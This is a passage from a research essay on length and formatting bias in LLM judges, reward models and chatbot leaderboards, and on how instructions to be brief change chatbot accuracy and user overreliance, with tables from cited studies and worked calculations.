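Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, dealt with this problem by lengthening answers without adding facts. Five LLMs judged 50 pairs, each made up of an original answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie or slightly preferred the original. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. For example, a judge that picked the longer answer 30 times, the shorter one 8 times and neither 12 times would score (30 − 8)/50, or +0.44.

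The table also gives each judge's bias toward markdown (the headings, lists and bold text that chatbots often use), measured the same way on pairs with identical content.

| Judge | Bias toward longer answers | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

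Claude's score means it picked the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. Llama's and Gemini Pro's scores are large enough that they are unlikely to be chance. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. A judge that chose on length alone would have done the same, so this result is only weak evidence that Llama and Gemini responded to content. Claude and GPT-4o did not favour padding, so their choices suggest that they could distinguish extra content from extra length.

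Length bias also appears in models that listen to spoken answers and judge them. When people had rated two answers as equally good, every model tested in *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) favoured the longer one.

### Reward models that learned to dislike length

Developers have tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on primary-school maths problems. Each model scored a wrong answer of about 184 words against a correct answer, which came in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477.

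| Reward model | Correct answer scored higher when concise | Correct answer scored higher when padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long. It did well on the padded answers only because the longer answer happened to be correct. The four newer models were much better at recognizing a concise correct answer, but padding often made them prefer a short wrong one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length. The small LLM that wrote the padding may have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score, so the penalty for length alone could be smaller than it appears in the table.

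A reward model can penalize padding and still favour longer answers in general. On a broader set of prompts, the correlation between score and length was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers to open questions often contain more useful information, a possibility the maths problems ruled out by holding correctness fixed.

Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias by editing the reward models' internal activity. They averaged the difference in this activity between padded and concise answers to the same questions, then removed that component before each model calculated a score. DeBERTa's success on padded correct answers fell from 84% to 47%, close to its result on concise ones, while the AllenAI model's rose from 56% to 76%.

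The same reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made them, on average, 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. So a developer who corrected only the length bias could still train a chatbot to give brief answers that sound certain. Steyvers and colleagues found that stated certainty affected people's confidence more consistently than length did, so users might give such a chatbot more authority than one whose answers were longer but expressed doubt.

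### Taking length out of the score

Leaderboards can correct for length without changing the raters. The standard method fits a logistic regression to the picks, with one term for how good the chatbot is and another for how much longer its answer is than its rival's. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{chatbot wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+\phi d)}}$$

where $s$ is the chatbot's strength relative to its rival, $d$ is the difference in length and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the rater. After estimating $s$ and $\phi$, the analyst sets $d$ to zero and calculates how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long.

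For example, a chatbot might win 60% of comparisons when its answer is much longer than its rival's ($d = 1$) and 27% when it is much shorter ($d = -1$). The corresponding values of $s + \phi d$ are the log odds, ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99:

$$s + \phi = 0.41, \qquad s - \phi = -0.99$$

Solving these gives $s = -0.29$ and $\phi = 0.70$. With $d$ at zero, the chatbot would win 43% of the time. If it writes the longer answer in 90% of the comparisons, its uncorrected win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 27%, or about 57%. The correction therefore moves it from above its rival to below it.

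In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied this method to AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline chatbot's. Their version also adjusts for the difficulty of each prompt and gives extra words less weight as the difference in length grows. To see how easily a chatbot could raise its score, they told several models either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible.

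| | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, ordinary win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise reduced its win rate by more than half before the correction for length and by about a sixth after it. The remaining loss could be uncorrected bias, or the concise answers could have left out something useful. A developer who judged chatbots by the uncorrected win rate would have had a strong reason to make them wordy. After the correction, the largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had benefited from the judge's length bias, whether or not they meant to.

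The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had been giving length more weight than Arena's voters did. Those voters also favour longer answers, so a closer match with their rankings doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias.

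The group that ran Chatbot Arena corrected its votes in a similar way. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the length term is the difference in length divided by the combined length:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression also included counts of headings, lists and bold text. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and the next largest, for lists, was 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual when comparing coefficients, the longer answer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That preference is modest, but controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 15th place, and controlling for formatting as well moved it to 18th.

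Length influenced Arena's voters more than formatting did, but three of Soumik's five model judges preferred markdown much more strongly than length. A chatbot trained on a model's picks may therefore add bullet points instead of the extra paragraphs that training on human votes would have produced. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended Arena's correction to emojis and emotional tone.

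Setting the length term to zero treats the whole effect of length as bias. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they explain more, the correction removes credit the chatbot earned. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Developers could also game the correction by making a chatbot cut short its answers to the prompts it handles worst. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and raise the chatbot's corrected score. Dubois and colleagues discourage this with a small penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes a poor result to the chatbot before attributing it to length.

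### Preferring an answer and believing it

Length bias in ratings is limited evidence about authority, because a vote records which of two answers someone preferred, and people can prefer an answer they don't believe. In the study by Watts and colleagues, when human annotators had found made-up information in both answers, people still picked a winner 53% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. The human votes can't mean that people accepted everything in the answers they chose.

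People may also choose a longer answer because it saves them from asking a second question. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants usually wanted to ask one when an answer had no explanation. Someone who votes for the explained answer may only want to know the reasons, perhaps to check them. Other voters may hardly read the answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, warns that some users may go by length, tone or formatting. Voting by length is closer to taking it as a sign of knowledge, but it could also be a quick way to finish voting.

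Some ratings favour length at the expense of accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety. These results are more relevant to overreliance, because a patient could act on the preferred answer. But the ratings don't show whether a rater missed an error or noticed it and still preferred the answer, and only a rater who missed it is likely to follow the bad advice.

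Voters also see the two answers side by side, which may exaggerate the effect of length. The same may be true of the experiments that showed the same people both long and short answers.

To help separate liking an answer from believing it, researchers could add a step to the usual comparison by asking raters how likely each answer is to be correct before they pick one. Each pair would contain a right and a wrong answer, with one chosen at random to be made longer. If padding a wrong answer won it more votes but did not make raters think it more likely to be correct, the length bias would reflect taste. If padding increased both its votes and its perceived likelihood of being correct, votes for longer answers would be a warning sign of overreliance.

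## What an instruction to be brief does to accuracy

Most of the experiments on length compared long and short versions of the same answer. In practice, a chatbot told to be brief may give a different answer, and a worse one. What matters to users is how often they accept something false, which depends on the error rate as well as on overreliance (the share of wrong answers they accept):

$$\text{share misled} = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

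If a length limit makes people slightly more sceptical but makes the chatbot wrong much more often, it leaves them worse off.

### Questions that assume something false

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tested whether 17 LLMs would repeat satire as fact. It turned stories from satirical sites such as The Onion and joke posts from forums into serious questions in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. There was no such plan, but one model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni.

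A model passed if it avoided presenting the satire as true, for example by saying it knew of no such event. Of the 876 prompts, 430 had neutral instructions or none, and 446 included an instruction to answer "in a concise manner", "in a few words" or something similar. Many questions appeared with more than one instruction, so there were fewer than 876 different questions.

When instructed to be brief, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and all three Claude models. The largest drop was about 20 points. The paper shows individual models' scores only in a chart. According to PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64%, which matches the largest drop. Other press coverage reports that GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%, though the paper's p-value for GPT-4o suggests a slightly smaller drop of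 roughly 9 points.

Giskard's explanation in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) is that a brief answer may not have room for a good rebuttal, which has to point out the false assumption, explain the error and give the correct information. But the six-word answer "I know of no such plan" would have passed. Perhaps an instruction to answer in a few words also makes a model more likely to supply the name or number that the question seems to require.

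The drop that Le Jeune and colleagues report is in resistance to misinformation, though they also tried the instructions on ordinary factual questions. People do ask chatbots questions with false assumptions, especially about health, but the result does not show that brief answers are 20 points less accurate in general.

### Could the judges have caused the drop?

LLMs also marked the answers, and some LLM judges favour longer ones. As a precaution, Le Jeune and colleagues had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judge each answer and used the majority decision. They also showed the judges one answer at a time, whereas researchers have usually found length bias when judges choose between a long answer and a short one. Each judge read a note explaining why the question was satirical, then decided whether the answer had repeated the satire.

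The researchers then checked 99 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 94.9% of them. Of the five mistakes, three went one way and two the other. If all three were brief answers that the judges had wrongly failed, then by a rough calculation, mistakes at that rate would explain about 4 points of a model's drop, which is a good part of GPT-4o's drop but not much of Gemini's.

That makes judge bias unlikely to explain the whole result, but doesn't rule it out. Ninety-nine verdicts is a small sample, and the researchers did not compare the judges' mistakes on long and short answers. They list their reliance on LLM judges as a limitation.

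### Newer models

*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes Giskard's next round of results, which covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These models resisted hallucination little or no better than their predecessors had about 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at debunking false claims that users stated outright, but no better when the question merely assumed the claim, which is where brevity reduced accuracy.

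Berenstein does not report scores for brief and neutral instructions separately, so it is still unclear whether the models of 2026 get worse when told to be brief. There is some reason to expect a smaller drop than in the first round, which deliberately left out reasoning models. A model that doesn't reason beforehand has to reason in the answer itself, so limiting the answer also limits its reasoning. A reasoning model can identify a false assumption before it answers and then write one sentence about it.

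### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

A brief answer can also be wrong because it leaves out a condition. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category of people instead of those in the study, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

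Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the LLMs' summaries as in the original abstracts. The researchers also tried one prompt that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts had one.

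| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better when asked. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's text is, reduced the odds by 76%.

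So the prompt explains some of the problem. It is unclear whether length explains any of it, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries or adjust for it. Some of the changes can't be due to a lack of space, since changing "was effective" to "is effective" saves no words. Human experts also avoided the problem when they summarized 100 medical articles for a medical journal's digest. Their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, while the LLMs' summaries had nearly five times the odds of a generalized conclusion.

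But leaving out conditions does save words. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, many of whom were taking other drugs. LLaMA's summary described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A stricter length limit would leave even less room for the doses and the 26 weeks, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that they are missing. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users were more likely to check an answer when it stated limits or conditions. Cutting those could therefore make an answer less accurate and users less likely to check it.

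### Problems on which brevity helped

The best case for brevity comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard tests, and small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems. Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes because they wrote too much, and reran those 115 problems on four large models and three small ones with a length limit, such as 50 words for a maths problem.

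When told to be brief, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. On the maths and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones. They did not improve in this way on reading comprehension, where a model has to combine information from several sentences. Accuracy declined when models could give only the final answer, so the best length was short but left room for more than that.

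Some of the gain probably comes from the way Hakim chose the problems. Suppose a model would solve each of a set of problems with half of all reasonable prompts. If a researcher collects the ones it got wrong with one prompt, its score on them will improve with almost any other prompt, whether or not that prompt asks for brevity. The same effect would lower the small models' scores slightly, because Hakim chose problems on which they had done well. A third prompt that changed the wording without asking for shorter answers would have shown how much of the gain was due to brevity.

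The 26-point gain also applies to only 115 problems, fewer than 8% of the total, so it amounts to about 30 more correct answers. If brevity lowered the large models' accuracy by just 2.2 points on the other 1,370, that would cancel the gain. Hakim didn't test brevity on those problems, and describes the reduction in the gap between large and small models as an upper bound, partly because the large models in the second test tended to overthink.

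These results don't contradict Phare's. In a maths problem, nothing in the question needs correcting, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. But when a question contains a false assumption, an extra sentence may correct it.

### Confused students and long answers

An accurate answer is of little use if the reader doesn't understand it, and long answers may be harder to understand. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from a university AI course in which students could ask GPT-4o mini for help. The study used another LLM to find 1,718 points at which a student was still confused after an earlier answer, then looked at what the student wrote after the next answer. These next answers averaged 442 words.

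Each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding and 10% higher odds that the student was still confused. Odds can make this sound larger than it is. Students showed understanding 11.7% of the time on average, and 20% lower odds would reduce that to about 9.6%. The difference between the extremes was larger. Students showed understanding 16.2% of the time after the shortest quarter of answers and 6.1% of the time after the longest quarter.

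Harder questions probably get longer answers and are also more likely to leave students confused. Because the lengths were not assigned at random, this could produce the whole pattern even if length had no effect. The content of an answer may matter more than its length. With length held constant, the odds of understanding were about twice as high when the answer included an analogy, a comparison or an example. Only 90 of the 1,718 answers included one, and a model told to be brief might well leave it out.

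Sharmin and colleagues also defined "understanding" loosely. They counted a student as understanding if the student said something like "got it" or moved on to a new topic without sounding confused. A student who accepted the answer without questioning it would do the same. If short answers do lead to more of these replies, the answers may be clearer, or students may be questioning them less.

### How far acceptance would have to fall

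Suppose a chatbot gets the press figures for GPT-4o on questions with false assumptions, so that its error rate rises from 26% to 37% when it is brief. Suppose also that users accept 60% of its wrong answers when they are long and 50% when they are short. Overreliance has fallen by 10 points, but the share of questions on which users accept something false has risen:

$$0.26 \times 0.60 = 15.6\% \qquad\qquad 0.37 \times 0.50 = 18.5\%$$

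To break even, acceptance of wrong answers would have to fall to 0.156/0.37, or about 42%. In general, it has to fall in the same proportion as the error rate rises:

$$\text{break-even acceptance} = \text{acceptance when long} \times \frac{\text{error rate when long}}{\text{error rate when short}}$$

The table applies this to other cases, always starting from 60%. The mixed case assumes that 5% of questions contain a false assumption, that the chatbot gets those wrong at GPT-4o's error rates, and that it gets 10% of all other questions wrong at either length.

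| Case | Errors when long | Errors when short | Break-even acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, false assumptions | 26% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, false assumptions | 16% | 36% | 27% |
| Mixed questions | 10.8% | 11.4% | 57% |
| Large models, Hakim's 115 problems | 59.8% | 33.5% | Over 100% |

In the last row, brief answers would mislead fewer people even if everyone believed all of them. In the mixed case, brief answers would mislead fewer people if acceptance dropped slightly. Whether a length limit reduces the number of people misled therefore depends mostly on what they ask. A limit is much riskier for a chatbot that answers questions about health rumours than for one that helps with arithmetic.

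Experiments with real users give some idea of how large a drop to expect. When Kim and colleagues removed the explanation from an answer, average acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 80% to 73%. A proportional drop would offset a rise in errors from 26% to about 28%, which is enough for the mixed case but far too little for a rise to 37%. The AI in the debater experiment lost about 30% of its persuasive effect, almost exactly the drop needed in the first row. But its messages were slow as well as short, and the experiment measured changes in opinion, not acceptance of answers. In the small study by Friedman and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were short than when they were medium-length, which would worsen the effect of any rise in errors.

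People who ask a question with a false assumption may also be especially unlikely to doubt a short answer based on that assumption, because they often believe it already.

The share misled also doesn't count the right answers that users miss out on. Suppose users accept 85% of right answers when the answers are long and 80% when they are short. With GPT-4o's error rates, they would accept a right answer to about 63 questions in 100 from the long-winded chatbot and 50 from the brief one. Most of that loss occurs because the brief chatbot gives fewer right answers, so even users who judged its answers perfectly could not avoid it.

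Dora notes that developers may shorten answers to lower costs and speed up replies, and recommends testing for factual errors first. A developer who shortens answers to reduce overreliance needs to run the same test, using questions that the chatbot's users actually ask. An instruction to be brief except when correcting the question is also worth testing. None of Phare's brief instructions included this exception.
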